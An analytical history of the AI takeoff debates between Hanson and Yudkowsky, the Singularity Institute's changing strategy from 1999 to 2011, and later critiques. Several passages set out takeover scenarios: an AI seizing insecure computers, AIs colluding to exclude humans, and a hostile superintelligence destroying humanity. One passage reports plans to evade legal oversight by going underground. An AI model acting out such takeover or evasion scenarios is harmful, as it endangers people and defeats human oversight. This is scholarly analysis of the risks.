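The programmer Hal Finney answered that computers still supplied a tiny share of the world's brainpower but would supply most of it within a few decades. Hanson replied that even then the economy might double every two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge. That rate is 41% growth a year, which economists would consider explosive.

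Yudkowsky's first long contribution, *Human AI to superhuman (Re: Max More)* (1998), was about a "seed AI", a program able to understand and rewrite itself. He described its progress in terms of the computing power available, the efficiency of the code, and the resulting intelligence. A more intelligent program can write more efficient code, which frees computing power for more intelligence. Yudkowsky expected a long bottleneck while the program couldn't yet understand its own architecture, and then a "sharp snap upwards" that would carry it past the human level.

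The size of the snap depended on how wasteful the first version was. If a crude seed AI needed a hundred times the computing power of a brain and then learned to run as efficiently as one, its old level of intelligence would take up only 1% of its hardware, and it could use the rest to get smarter. If the programmers had written efficient code from the start, the AI would have no such reserve and might stay near the human level for years, with ten as Yudkowsky's upper limit.

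Hanson asked what these conclusions were based on, if not other cases of growing intelligence. He drew three lessons from human history, which Yudkowsky quoted in his reply of 8 September: people make the easy improvements first, whole economies improve together instead of one creature improving itself, and most growth comes from many small improvements. Yudkowsky thought the comparison was wrong because evolution had improved human brains from outside, whereas a seed AI would improve itself. He expected progress to be either very easy or very hard, depending on whether each gain in intelligence produced enough efficiency to make the next gain possible.

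They then argued about the history of AI. Hanson (1998) replied in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* that if a few big insights explained most of the field's progress, someone could write them on one page, and anyone who understood it would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Yudkowsky admired EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that could improve its own rules of thumb. But Lenat had concluded that most of the big insights were already found, and had turned to collecting huge numbers of small facts for his Cyc project. Hanson added that history showed sudden jumps in growth rates but not in levels. For instance, the number of Cro-Magnons hadn't risen a hundredfold in a few years.

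Yudkowsky answered that Lenat was wrong and that Cyc had failed its major goals. He summed up five important AI systems or ideas in about a sentence each, and general relativity in two. The relativity example arguably helps Hanson, because Yudkowsky admitted that understanding those two sentences takes years. Yudkowsky's better point was that the Cro-Magnons weren't a fair test. Evolution had made them smarter, and they used their intelligence to build up culture and population, but they couldn't use it to redesign their brains.

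### Income and growth as measures

On 17 September, Hanson tried to narrow the argument by listing ten processes, including scientific progress, the growth of cities and advances in computer hardware, and asking which of them Yudkowsky would accept as a guide to how intelligence grows. Yudkowsky replied, "None, of course," and said he neither knew nor cared about "very rapid world economic growth". He predicted that an intelligence about five times the human level would move very quickly to nanotechnology and to billions of times the human level. He said the good reasons for believing this were accessible only through technical knowledge.

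Hanson objected the next day that "a billion times human power" had no clear meaning, since machines were already that much faster at arithmetic. He argued that the important thing was how well a mind solves real problems, and proposed measuring this by the income it could earn. He proposed using economic growth rates to measure timing, and said Yudkowsky should suggest other measures if he rejected these.

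The request was reasonable, and Hanson's measures do keep people from treating raw speed as intelligence. But neither measure would register an AI that its developer keeps in-house to design better AI, and a system that could seize resources wouldn't need to earn them. Yudkowsky did give a different kind of timeline. He thought that with as much computing power as a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could create an AI of superhuman scientific ability within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

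### Computers that speed up computer design

The closest thing Hanson could find to a coherent argument for explosive growth was on Yudkowsky's website. In *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (1998), Hanson quoted it at length. Human researchers double the speed of computers about every two years. Suppose that computers as capable as people, which Yudkowsky expected around 2035 at the old rate of progress, take over the research. They need two years for the first doubling. They then run twice as fast, so the next two years of thinking take them one calendar year, and the two after that take six months. The total is

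2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 / (1 − ½) = 4 years,

at which point computing power becomes infinite. After ten doublings, computers would be 1,024 times as fast, with less than a day and a half left on the clock.

Hanson couldn't tell whose thinking was supposed to determine how fast computer hardware improved, so he criticised two versions of the argument. If it was the thinking of humanity as a whole, hardware should have improved as the population grew. But for most of history it hadn't improved at all, and since 1930 the population had tripled without a matching change in hardware's doubling time. If only hardware researchers counted, the doubling time should have shortened in proportion to their number over the previous half century. Hanson believed it hadn't, though he had no figures and asked the list for some. He also didn't think that doubling the number of researchers the following year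 would halve the doubling time.

The second objection is the stronger one, and a small change to the sum shows how much it matters. Let each doubling take r times as much work as the one before. The explosion then takes 4 / (2 − r) years, provided r is less than 2:

| Extra work per doubling | Time until the explosion |
|---|---|
| none (r = 1) | 4 years |
| 50% (r = 1.5) | 8 years |
| 90% (r = 1.9) | 40 years |
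| 100% (r = 2) | never: a doubling every two years |

If the number of researchers had grown by 50% during each doubling while the doubling time stayed the same, this would suggest r = 1.5, and the explosion would still happen but take twice as long. If their number had doubled each time, there would be no explosion. This calculation treats two researchers as equal to one who thinks twice as fast, which is probably unfair to Yudkowsky, since a team has to divide up the work and some steps can't start until others finish. But the sum also leaves out the time needed to run experiments and build chip factories, which wouldn't shrink just because the designers think faster.

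Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen commenters, pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next, and probably couldn't have built current chips without the earlier ones. The result so far was exponential growth, and he saw no reason for it to become explosive.

Yudkowsky defended the sum as an illustration of positive feedback, not as a forecast, and agreed that nothing justified continuing the doublings forever. But he also called it a lower bound, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. Hanson rightly rejected this. A scenario that leaves out some causes of faster progress isn't a lower bound if its other assumptions are too optimistic. Hanson called Yudkowsky's longer analysis "suggestive prose".

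Hanson then tried to write down Yudkowsky's argument in terms of computing power (P), the optimisation of the code (O) and intelligence (I). He supposed that an AI could work on any of the three, and that its rate of success would depend on the current level of all of them. Yudkowsky agreed with this translation, apart from one quibble, in *AI big wins* (1998). He expected human engineers to keep supplying the hardware until the AI was far beyond them, so the early explosion would have to come from O and I. He also claimed that when a system's rate of improvement depends on its own level, any reasonable equation gives a curve that is "either flat or sharp".

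That is false in general. If the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of the current level, the level eventually grows roughly with the square of time, so it keeps rising without ever exploding. Yudkowsky's own message contains another counterexample, ordinary technological progress, which he described as feeding on itself and growing exponentially. To show that a seed AI would take off sharply, he needed evidence about how strongly intelligence helps produce more intelligence. Neither he nor Hanson had such evidence from machines improving themselves.

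### Growth and the danger of war

Yudkowsky and Hanson said very little in these posts about making AI itself safe. Yudkowsky listed the destruction of humanity by a superintelligence among the outcomes his theory couldn't rule out, but offered no hypothesis about it. In his comment on Vinge, he had advised against building fixed goals into an AI because it might reinterpret the words, so that "serve humans" could come to mean something terrible. He preferred to let a superintelligence work out for itself what was good. He warned readers that he would side with superintelligence if it came to a choice between it and humanity. Hanson didn't press him on this and kept asking about growth rates.

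Hanson and Yudkowsky began discussing risk only after 30 September, when Hanson announced *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), the model in which machines take over human jobs and growth rises about tenfold. Yudkowsky replied the next day that such a comparatively orderly transition was improbable and, if it did happen, would probably end in "the violent death of a significant fraction of mankind". He argued that growth that fast would shatter national economies and that people freed from work wouldn't necessarily live in peaceful leisure. He remarked that in the Middle Ages, those who didn't work for a living had generally spent their time on wars of conquest.

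For the main argument he referred Hanson to *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud argued that self-replicating factories, or military production fully automated by advanced AI, would end the stalemate that nuclear weapons had produced. A country with such factories could repeatedly double its arsenal at little cost, so each rival would feel pressure to start building first. Once the arsenals were large and close together, at sea and in space, whoever struck first would have an advantage. New weapons might also threaten nuclear forces, and if they were secret and untested, every government would be unsure whether it could still retaliate.

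Gubrud connected this military danger to the economy. He argued that local automated production would replace much of world trade, removing one of the main reasons for countries to keep the peace. Wage labour would disappear, and governments would have to find another way to support people while competing for newly accessible resources in the oceans and in space. He didn't think one country would gain a decisive lead, because nuclear weapons would deter attack while others caught up, so he saw the danger as a race between rough equals. He wanted arms control with verification, limits on military forces and, eventually, an integrated international security system.

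By Hanson's figures, in an economy that doubles every eighteen months, a country six months ahead of an otherwise equal rival produces 26% more. At 3% annual growth, the same lead means producing only about 1.5% more. Faster growth therefore leaves a country that waits further behind its rivals, whether or not any AI has goals of its own.

Hanson had read Gubrud's paper and discussed it with him at length by email, but wasn't convinced. He replied that technology was changing much faster than it had a thousand years earlier, yet it wasn't clear that wars had become worse. Even if Gubrud was right to predict wars, Hanson didn't see how that was an objection to his own predictions, which were about growth, wages and population. This is a fair defence of the equations, but they describe steady growth. A major war would interrupt that growth and destroy much of the capital that people in the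 model live on.

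## The Singularity Institute's changing plans, 1999 to 2011

In 1998 Yudkowsky told Hanson that he neither knew nor cared about rapid economic growth. A year later, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky 1999) set out a plan for superhuman AI that needed a new industry, and proposed a nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, to help create that industry. By April 2001 the institute existed and he had dropped the plan to create an industry. By 2004 he was scolding a colleague for thinking about investors at all. Most of these changes follow from his estimate of how much outside help a small team would need.

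### An AI industry as the route to superintelligence

Yudkowsky released the plan on 1 January 2000. He thought nanotechnology was the invention most likely to wipe out humanity, and that a superhuman AI could prevent this if it came first. He therefore set a target of 2010 for the AI, though he would have preferred 2005. He chose these dates as deadlines for beating nanotechnology and said they weren't the most likely ones.

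He also thought that a seed AI, the self-improving program he had described to Hanson, was too complex for any single project with realistic funding. The Web had grown fast because a few people wrote the core protocols and the rest of the world supplied the content. AI could grow the same way:

1. Volunteers write an open-source core called Aicore, which anyone can use and modify. The institute pays for the prototype.
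2. Companies add modules for their own fields. A firm that wants to analyse its cash flow describes how cash flow behaves, and the core supplies the planning, prediction and general reasoning.
3. The first big market is programming, where the AI finds bugs and makes software cheaper to write and maintain. By Yudkowsky's figure, information technology made up half of all American capital spending, so even boring savings would persuade firms to adopt it.
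4. Profits draw in more programmers and more private companies with ideas of their own. More computers run the AI, and the improvements they find go back into the shared code.
5. The commercial versions come to resemble a seed AI's design. A project funded by the institute then uses the industry's advances to build the real thing, and runs it on rented supercomputers.

Programming was a clever choice of market because an AI that understands source code is also closer to being able to rewrite itself. The plan also depended on the hardware business. The cost of a chip factory kept doubling, and Yudkowsky worried that people were starting to wonder whether they needed the fastest new computer. If they stopped buying new computers, chip makers couldn't afford the factories that made processors for supercomputers.

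The plan relied on a gradual economic build-up to reach an abrupt event. It included little about what the AI would want. The seed AI was to improve itself until it could "decide what to do next", and the main dangers in the plan were arriving too late and being stopped. Yudkowsky suggested keeping copies of the work offshore so that the project could move to Australia or China if American law interfered, and designing the project so that it could go underground if necessary.

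### A private team and the problem of goals

Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. He then declared much of the plan obsolete in a note he added to it. He wrote that the AI industry might be unnecessary, that the institute no longer intended to work in the open, and that a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages. He explained that he now understood seed AI better and thought it might take fewer resources. The old plan would still be a valid fallback if seed AI turned out to be harder than expected.

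The note argues only that the institute could probably manage without an AI industry, not that such an industry would be dangerous. The stronger reason for secrecy came from a change in Yudkowsky's view of goals. In 1998 he had preferred to let a superintelligence work out for itself what was good, but *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) treats benevolence as something that designers have to build in. It describes, at book length, the features and mental architecture that a benevolent AI would need, and how its psychology might differ from a human's. If benevolence takes special design work, publishing a powerful AI core and inviting the whole software industry to extend it is a bad idea, because most people who use it won't have done that work.

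The possible shortage of time was also a reason to avoid commercial routes. On a mailing list in January 2002, Yudkowsky considered starting a company to raise the money. With enough time, he could take it public, sell the stock and turn it into a private foundation, or start again with a nonprofit if the company failed. But he thought there might be a "horrendous time crunch", and said he had only made progress by working directly on the singularity. When someone asked what an AI company could sell after six months, he said it could produce a toy program completely off the path to general AI. As a nonprofit, the institute could try to build seed AI directly and accept useful by-products whenever they appeared.

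### What to tell investors

Other AI researchers did need investors. In December 2004 Ben Goertzel (2004), who was developing a system called Novamente, appealed for help on SL4, a mailing list for people who took superhuman AI seriously. He thought consulting income would pay for general AI too slowly. About a week later, Justin Corwin posted an essay to the list, *Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, hoping to explain to investors what AI was good for.

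Corwin offered no figure. He called a conservative estimate "nearly impossible", because it needed three assumptions that he couldn't establish:

- AI affects the economy before it transforms everything else. Corwin thought this quite possible, if only because people with money would spend it frantically in the last week to avert the apocalypse.
- Progress pauses long enough for someone to value AI products in ordinary terms. Limited computing power might provide such a pause, but a given design could just as easily stall at the level of a mouse as at the level of a human.
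- The developers keep control of what they build. Governments might step in, rivals might make the same breakthrough, or thieves might copy the software.

Corwin did sketch a profitable period. AI would start at the level of simple animals and advance in stages, with a plateau at each. It would take over decisions too messy for ordinary software but too simple to need a person, and this range would widen to include both simpler and harder decisions. He admitted that he had no real evidence of how long this period would last. After it, general upheaval would overwhelm any economic hopes.

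Yudkowsky's main complaint, in a passage-by-passage reply on 29 December, was that Corwin's essay left out recursive self-improvement. He argued that there may be "a nice little decade when AI makes money" if AI improves only as fast as people build better computers, but that this decade will never happen if an AI still below the human level becomes able to improve itself. Commercial success could even set off the intelligence explosion, he thought, because a company whose AI earned a billion dollars might buy it a new supercomputer. The 1999 plan included the hope that the industry would do more or less this.

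He also thought that researchers who invent clever arguments to convince investors that AI can make money come to believe that this is the important issue. Yudkowsky cared about whether someone would build a Friendly AI before someone else "hacks together a self-improving thing that goes FOOM". He thought the second task was easier. He argued that safety had to shape a plan from the beginning, because adding a paragraph about it at the end doesn't change what anyone does.

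Corwin had written that AI would "most likely" redefine human activity. In part of his reply, Yudkowsky objected to raising the same doubt again at every later step of a plan. Suppose you are 60% sure that a coin lands heads nine times in ten, and 40% sure that it is fair. The chance of three heads in a row is 0.6 × 0.9³ + 0.4 × 0.5³, or 49%. Applying the 60% again at every flip gives (0.6 × 0.9)³, or 16%, which is far too low.

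The arithmetic is right, but Yudkowsky used it to introduce a bigger claim without arguing for it. Corwin's "most likely" referred to an event that changes human activity as much as, say, electric power did, while Yudkowsky told readers to assume an AI that could rewrite the solar system. He gave no more evidence for a self-improvement threshold than Corwin gave for a profitable decade. He also told Corwin that nobody can say how hard a problem is until they know exactly how to solve it. That is a good rule, and it applies equally to the institute's belief that a small private team might be enough.

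### Local and majoritarian strategies

Yudkowsky (2006) set out the reasoning more generally in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for a collection that Oxford University Press published in 2008. He sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. He considered strategies that need everyone unworkable, because a single defector can ruin them. A majoritarian strategy needs most of some large group, such as voters, legislators or AI researchers. A local strategy needs only enough talent, determination and money in one place to complete a particular task.

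Yudkowsky thought local strategies were usually the most plausible, because raising a hundred million dollars is hard but much easier than pushing through a global political change. He added that a majoritarian movement takes decades, more than one person's working life, and a good deal of luck, and that people overestimate the odds because history books mostly cover the movements that succeeded.

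The kind of strategy that suits AI depends on what the first powerful system can do. If that system can't cause a catastrophe by itself, and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a few hostile ones, a majoritarian strategy can work. Researchers copy each other's successes, and laws can penalise those whose systems do damage. Some people will still build bad systems, but the world survives them. This resembles a gradual takeoff through markets, where many firms sell systems of similar ability.

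Yudkowsky warned against counting on this. The first AI to pass some threshold, such as the ability to keep improving itself, might be able to destroy humanity if it was hostile, or stop any hostile AI from arising if it was Friendly. The outcome would then depend on whoever built it. Persuading 95% of developers to be careful would achieve little if one of the remaining 5% finished first.

### From a local takeoff to a small project

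An abrupt, local takeoff thus leads to the conclusion that a small, careful project should try to build the first superintelligence and get its goals right in advance. The conclusion needs at least five premises:

| Premise | If it is false |
|---|---|
| A self-improving AI pulls ahead before rivals or governments can react | People have time to correct failures and pass laws |
| The gains stay inside one project | Many developers have similar systems, and no single project decides the outcome |
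| The leading AI can stop later rivals | A hostile AI can still arrive after the Friendly one |
| Good goals require deliberate design | The first project may turn out well whoever runs it |
| A small team can find the right design, and know that it has, before anyone less careful finishes | The careful team loses the race or launches something unsafe |

Yudkowsky wrote in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) that a takeoff lasting two years, rather than days, would still support the argument. That seems right if rivals are more than two years behind and can't copy the work, but a slower takeoff makes the argument depend more on the second premise. In the same essay, he wrote that he expected bad goals by default because researchers with shallow insights would build an AI that improved itself haphazardly. Its values might drift along the way, and they would freeze once it was smart enough to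 preserve them.

The fifth premise is the weakest. The other four make it more important for a careful team to win, but give no reason to think that it will. The need for deliberate design counts against the careful team. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a participant says that the fastest route to AGI is probably a massive kluge of machine learning and narrow algorithms, which is very different from a system designed for safety from the ground up. The careful team therefore has to solve a harder problem with fewer people, in less time. Yudkowsky held in 2013 that civilisation wasn't handling the problem, so someone should just get on with it. This is a reason to try only if the same people wouldn't have a better chance doing something else.

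Another option was to enhance human intelligence first. Yudkowsky discussed this in the 2006 chapter, writing that he had no strong confidence that Friendly AI was easier or safer than enhancement, and that he might switch jobs if someone found a good enough enhancement technique. In 2008, Hanson criticized the Institute's strategy on different grounds, disputing that a takeoff would be local.

### The institute in 2011

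The institute increasingly described its work in public as reducing risk. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues say its aim is to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The 1999 plan had been to bring about such an explosion as soon as possible.

The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) gives the institute's mission as ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society. The institute would pursue this by solving open problems in Friendly AI theory, attracting people and money, and running itself better. The plan contains no target date and no AI product. It calls the institute the only organisation dedicated to mitigating catastrophic risks from AI, but the institute's ambitions were modest. With another $500,000, it would hire two more full-time researchers and run a two-week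 summer programme for mathematics and computing prodigies.

The institute had also found a substitute for the industry that was supposed to supply programmers and money. Its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, drew about a thousand people and was beginning to make a profit. LessWrong, then the institute's own site, had more than 100,000 visitors a month and brought in donors and potential researchers. The institute therefore did not have to please investors, but most of its supporters were now people who already found its arguments persuasive.

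The plan lists "detailed models of pathways to intelligence explosion" among the work still to be done, so after eleven years the institute still lacked a model of the event its strategy depended on. It also hadn't given up the idea of building the AI. In a video that went online in 2011, Yudkowsky said that his job was to figure out how to build a Friendly AI and then build one. He said that someone had to do it and that the institute was that someone.

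### Whether the plan helped start a race

The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and later turned away from building Friendly AI itself, mainly because alignment looked too hard. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Wei Dai, a computer engineer, argues that the plan to build it was bad even given what people knew at the time. Wei Dai had been urging the institute since 2004 to publicise the dangers of AI and explore ways to enhance human intelligence.

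He charges that the plan made it hard for anyone calling for a pause to get attention or money, and that it was bound to draw competitors such as DeepMind and OpenAI into the race. He points to Shane Legg, who learned of AGI from a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, after Yudkowsky introduced him to the investor Peter Thiel.

A commenter on the post replies that Wei Dai treats trying to build Friendly AI and telling the world about superintelligence as one decision, when the institute could have done either without the other. Talks and introductions were part of telling the world, and Wei Dai himself had recommended more publicity in 2004. The commenter doubts that Demis Hassabis started DeepMind to beat the institute to superintelligence, and guesses that Hassabis didn't expect the institute to build anything powerful. DeepMind's research also went in a very different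 technical direction from the institute's.

I find no good answer to this in the DeepMind case, but the date of the talk matters.

In 2000 Yudkowsky's published plan was to get programmers and Silicon Valley millionaires excited about building AI, and he wasn't yet warning people about it. So if the talk helped to create DeepMind, it had roughly the effect he originally wanted. The reply also doesn't answer the other half of Wei Dai's charge. An organisation that tells its supporters someone has to build superintelligence makes it harder for them to argue that nobody should.

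Wei Dai's remaining objections would apply even if no one else had joined in. He argued that the institute was relying on its own untested theory of ethics. A small team would probably miss some hidden safety problems and could never be confident enough to justify launching, so the plan was pointless unless the team was reckless enough to launch anyway. Success would also have given a few people world-altering power, which most of the public wouldn't have agreed to.

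The commenter accepts that these are serious problems but thinks any project that builds superintelligence will have them, including a large international one. On this view, the plan's faults don't refute it, because its defenders always presented it as a very bad plan that was better than the others. Another participant recalls that Carl Shulman, a researcher who worked with the institute, argued early on for a small team because it could abandon a design it couldn't show to be safe. MIRI did eventually stop, which suggests that the cautious version of the plan was at least possible, but this didn't stop anyone else.

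Wei Dai's preferred alternative was to delay AI while raising a generation of exceptionally intelligent researchers, for example through embryo selection. The commenter expects that more geniuses would speed up dangerous AI as well as safety research, since most of today's geniuses don't work on safety. Yudkowsky had identified a separate difficulty in 2006, which is that delay needs the cooperation of a great many people who have reasons to continue developing AI.

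## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate of 2008 and the theories that followed it

The Singularity Institute's strategy made sense only if one project could pull far ahead of everyone else. Hanson doubted that one could, and in late 2008 he and Yudkowsky argued about it on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of their in-person debate in 2011.

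Both men expected AI to transform the economy. Hanson thought past trends pointed to a transition lasting several years, some time in the next century, after which the world economy would grow a hundred or a thousand times as fast. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to go from obscurity to being far smarter than anything else within weeks or hours. Hanson accepted that if this was true, and nobody could stop other people from trying, the only reasonable strategy was to be first with an AI that reliably had good goals, but he didn't believe the premises.

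### A firm that improves its own tools

Hanson began with the business plan of an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are each useful for improving the others. It plans to spend millions improving them in a rapid cycle while keeping the main results to itself. Once its costs are low enough to dominate most industries, it will expand suddenly and more or less take over the world. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. People have always used tools to make better tools, but he thought the resulting bursts of improvement usually ended quickly, and that at most three in history had substantially changed the growth of the world economy.

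The closest real case Hanson knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that a look at modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

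Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak, because his inventions added very little to his scientific ability. A better mouse didn't give him a better brain, whereas an AI that improves its own thinking is then better at designing the next improvement. This difference is real, so Engelbart's failure doesn't rule out a takeover by a self-improving AI. But the case for such a takeover then depends on how much each improvement helps with the next, which nobody had measured in 1998 or has measured since. EURISKO, the program Yudkowsky had admired in 1998, did modify its own rules of thumb, but he acknowledged that it soon stopped improving.

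### Whether one project could outgrow the world

Hanson could imagine the whole AI sector growing very fast, but he couldn't see why one project would leave all the others behind. He called this issue, locality, "the real sticking point". He listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. The gap widens if early wins make later ones easier, if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if the leader can easily seize a resource and defend it. It narrows if competitors buy from one another, can see what the others are doing, or build to common standards. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, but the pioneers of farming and industry dominated their rivals much less. Hanson attributed this difference mainly to information leaking more easily.

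Yudkowsky accepted the list and added a few factors, including how quickly a competitor can turn its output into a new input. He also pointed out that an AI that took over the internet's poorly defended computers might be able to keep other AIs out.

Hanson thought futurists underestimated how much people depend on one another. In a 1999 essay that he quoted during the debate, he used the term "dreams of autarky" for visions of self-sufficient space colonies, factories that make everything on site, and small groups whose technology outgrows the rest of the world's. He wrote that isolated groups become more capable over time, but that groups that trade do too, and stay far ahead.

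Yudkowsky replied that a machine could take over the work of its own supply chain. He guessed that if someone sent a modern computer back to 1950, even the Soviet Union couldn't use it to take over the world, because making more computers takes chip factories. A nanofactory that could copy itself wouldn't need them. If researchers also ran as software at ten thousand times human speed, a fifty-minute lead would give them nearly a year of work. Hanson saw no general law that production becomes more local, and noted that if it stayed spread out, an AI would have more trouble building what it needed in secret. Yudkowsky thought the AI might need only a few proteins ordered by mail. Hanson replied that this assumed a week-old AI would be extremely intelligent.

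Much of Yudkowsky's argument here depends on molecular manufacturing. Without it, an AI might still surpass every rival at research, but it would have to use other people's factories to turn most of its inventions into physical power.

Yudkowsky's better argument doesn't assume that a single AI pulls ahead. AIs might trade improvements with one another and stay roughly equal, but people couldn't install those improvements in their own brains. The AIs as a group could then leave humanity behind, and might easily agree to cut it out of the system. Hanson replied that AIs would need property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and wouldn't want to endanger these by exterminating people. But those institutions protect people only if the AIs can't design rules that cover themselves and exclude humans. Human societies have often kept property secure among citizens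 while enslaving or dispossessing others.

### Brain emulations that research themselves

Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts, argued that even brain emulation, the technology Hanson expected to arrive first, could lead to a sudden local takeoff. He described an emulation project by the research done so far (s), the computer hardware available (h) and the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run (e). Research then accumulates at the rate

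ds/dt = h × e(s).

Better software lets the project run more AI researchers, who write better software. Suppose the software's efficiency, e, is proportional to the stock of research, s. The stock then doubles at a steady pace, say once a year. If the project suddenly gets ten times the hardware, the stock doubles every five weeks instead. If e rises only with the square root of s, each doubling takes about 40% longer than the one before, but ten times the hardware still makes each doubling ten times faster. So a project could speed up sharply just by getting more computers, even if its research had diminishing returns.

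Shulman thought such a project could get the resources it needed. A government could hand over a large share of the country's server farms, enough to run many millions of emulated workers. A private project could sell music, games and books online without revealing who had made them, or secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives. He considered it absurd to expect a government that understood the stakes to leave such a firm alone.

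Hanson called this "a basic economic confusion". Suppose an emulated engineer could earn $100 an hour from outside customers. A project that uses the engineer for its own research gives up that $100, even if the engineer costs only $10 an hour to run. In economic terms, its research costs as much as that of a rival who hires people at $100 an hour. Shulman answered that selling the technology would mean losing sole control of the design, so the leader might profit more by keeping it. Customers also wouldn't pay $100 an hour for each of a million new engineers. Both points reduce what the project gives up, so Hanson's objection is weakest in the case Shulman described, a large and secret lead. James Miller, another guest contributor, argued that a rival with worse emulations could still raise all the money it wanted if investors expected it to profit eventually, but that money helps only if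 the rival has time to spend it.

The effects of brain emulation depend largely on which part of the technology arrives last. If scanning and brain models are ready while computers are still expensive, emulations will displace workers gradually as computing gets cheaper. Hanson conceded that a single group could gain enormous wealth if it made the last breakthrough in modelling when computers were already cheap.

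### Many pieces of knowledge or a few insights

One project could also pull ahead if it found a few powerful ideas that others lacked. Hanson distinguished a system's architecture, its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small modular ones. Developers can share and accumulate content, so they'll tend to advance together if most progress comes from it, but if progress comes from architecture, a single insight might put one project far ahead.

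As in 1998, they argued about this using the example of Cyc, Lenat's project to collect facts. Lenat thought AIs learned slowly because they knew so little. Hanson found this reasonable and thought any serious AI project would want to import Cyc's knowledge. Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He proposed replacing every English word in a program with a random symbol and seeing what the program could still do. He argued that the chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before, but Cyc would have little left beyond some simple mathematics. Hanson replied that doing this to every word a person spoke or heard would destroy that person's ability to converse too.

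Yudkowsky's best evidence for the importance of a mind's architecture was the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. Their brains have much the same gross structure, yet nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France. This suggests that modest changes to a mind's design can have enormous effects. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because humans also inherit a vast stock of language and knowledge. Hanson said that an AI would also need some way to inherit large parts of this stock.

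Hanson also tried to estimate how many insights a takeover would need. If twenty insights each doubled a system's effectiveness, and each arrived just in time to help find the next, the system would become about a million times as effective (2²⁰). He thought even this was nowhere near enough, and said he had seen no such run of insights in AI research, only endless variations on a few old architectures. In a 2010 post he compared minds to cities. New York's land is worth trillions because of how the city is organised, but nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to suddenly produce a far more valuable city, because cities work by getting a great many details right.

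### Growth theory or a new feedback loop

Hanson wanted to analyse takeoff with concepts that thousands of growth economists had tested over decades. Yudkowsky objected that those economists had experience only with humans. He complained that the AIs in Hanson's models were "little black boxes" that behaved like people but cost less. He wanted to know what would happen when someone opened the box and made the brain bigger, faster or better designed. He thought a model that only counted workers would miss the main effect, because ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred can do in a century, and four chimpanzees don't add up to one human.

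Yudkowsky's own theory developed his earlier reply about the Cro-Magnons. He distinguished the process that improves things from the things it improves, and argued that an AI rewriting its own code would improve the process itself. He compared this to an investor who stops spending the interest on a bond and starts reinvesting it. When an output that used to follow a fixed schedule, y = f(t), feeds back into its own growth, the equation becomes dy/dt = f(y). He still expected the result either to fizzle out or to explode, because growth would stay between those extremes only if diminishing returns followed exactly the right law. He called this narrow possibility the "soft-takeoff keyhole".

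The bond is an awkward example for the claim that feedback loops either fizzle or explode, because reinvesting at 5% interest steadily doubles the investor's money about every fourteen years. Hanson made a similar point about economies. Dozens of factors in an economy speed one another up in loops, yet the total usually grows exponentially, with rare jumps to a faster rate. A model of two factors that leaves out everything else, including diminishing returns, can easily produce explosive growth.

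Yudkowsky used evidence from human evolution as well as equations. He argued that the brains of human ancestors had improved under roughly constant evolutionary pressure, with no sign that progress got harder. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans didn't take ten times as long as the one before it, and the human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. This counts against steeply diminishing returns to intelligence below the human level, but it provides little evidence about what happens above that level, or about how quickly an engineer, human or artificial, could make the same gains.

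The theory did less well on Hanson's own historical test. He argued that if changes in how minds work matter most, they should coincide with the great accelerations in growth. But writing didn't cause farming, and scientific thinking had appeared in many places without starting an industrial revolution. Yudkowsky said Hanson was reading too much into the theory, and that population or output was a poor measure of how fast knowledge improves. Hanson then asked why anyone should expect such a change to cause the next acceleration if such changes hadn't caused the past ones. Yudkowsky could reply that no earlier change had let minds fully redesign themselves, but then his prediction could be neither confirmed nor refuted from history.

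### War, trade and the goals of the first AI

In the post "Total Tech Wars", Hanson warned that believing a technology is winner-take-all can create the conflict people expect. If each side thinks the other wants total victory, neither will share technology, tolerate internal dissent or spend on anything except getting ahead. People can describe any new technology as winner-take-all, he wrote, so anyone who thinks AI is special needs to explain why. He wanted firms to expect one another to seek ordinary profits and become interdependent, and so to do the same.

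Yudkowsky answered that it depended on how steep the technology was, and described three possibilities:

- **Smooth:** nobody can take over, even if competitors share nothing.
- **Steep:** one competitor pulls ahead if they keep their discoveries to themselves, but not if they share them.
- **Cliffs:** even after everyone has shared everything up to a certain day, the next discovery gives one competitor the option of taking over.

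A self-fulfilling prophecy is possible only in a steep landscape. Yudkowsky classed nanotechnology as steep and AI as having cliffs. This is a good reply to Hanson's general warning, but it leaves a practical problem. People who can't tell the two apart may refuse to share because they expect a cliff, and so cause the race that sharing would have prevented.

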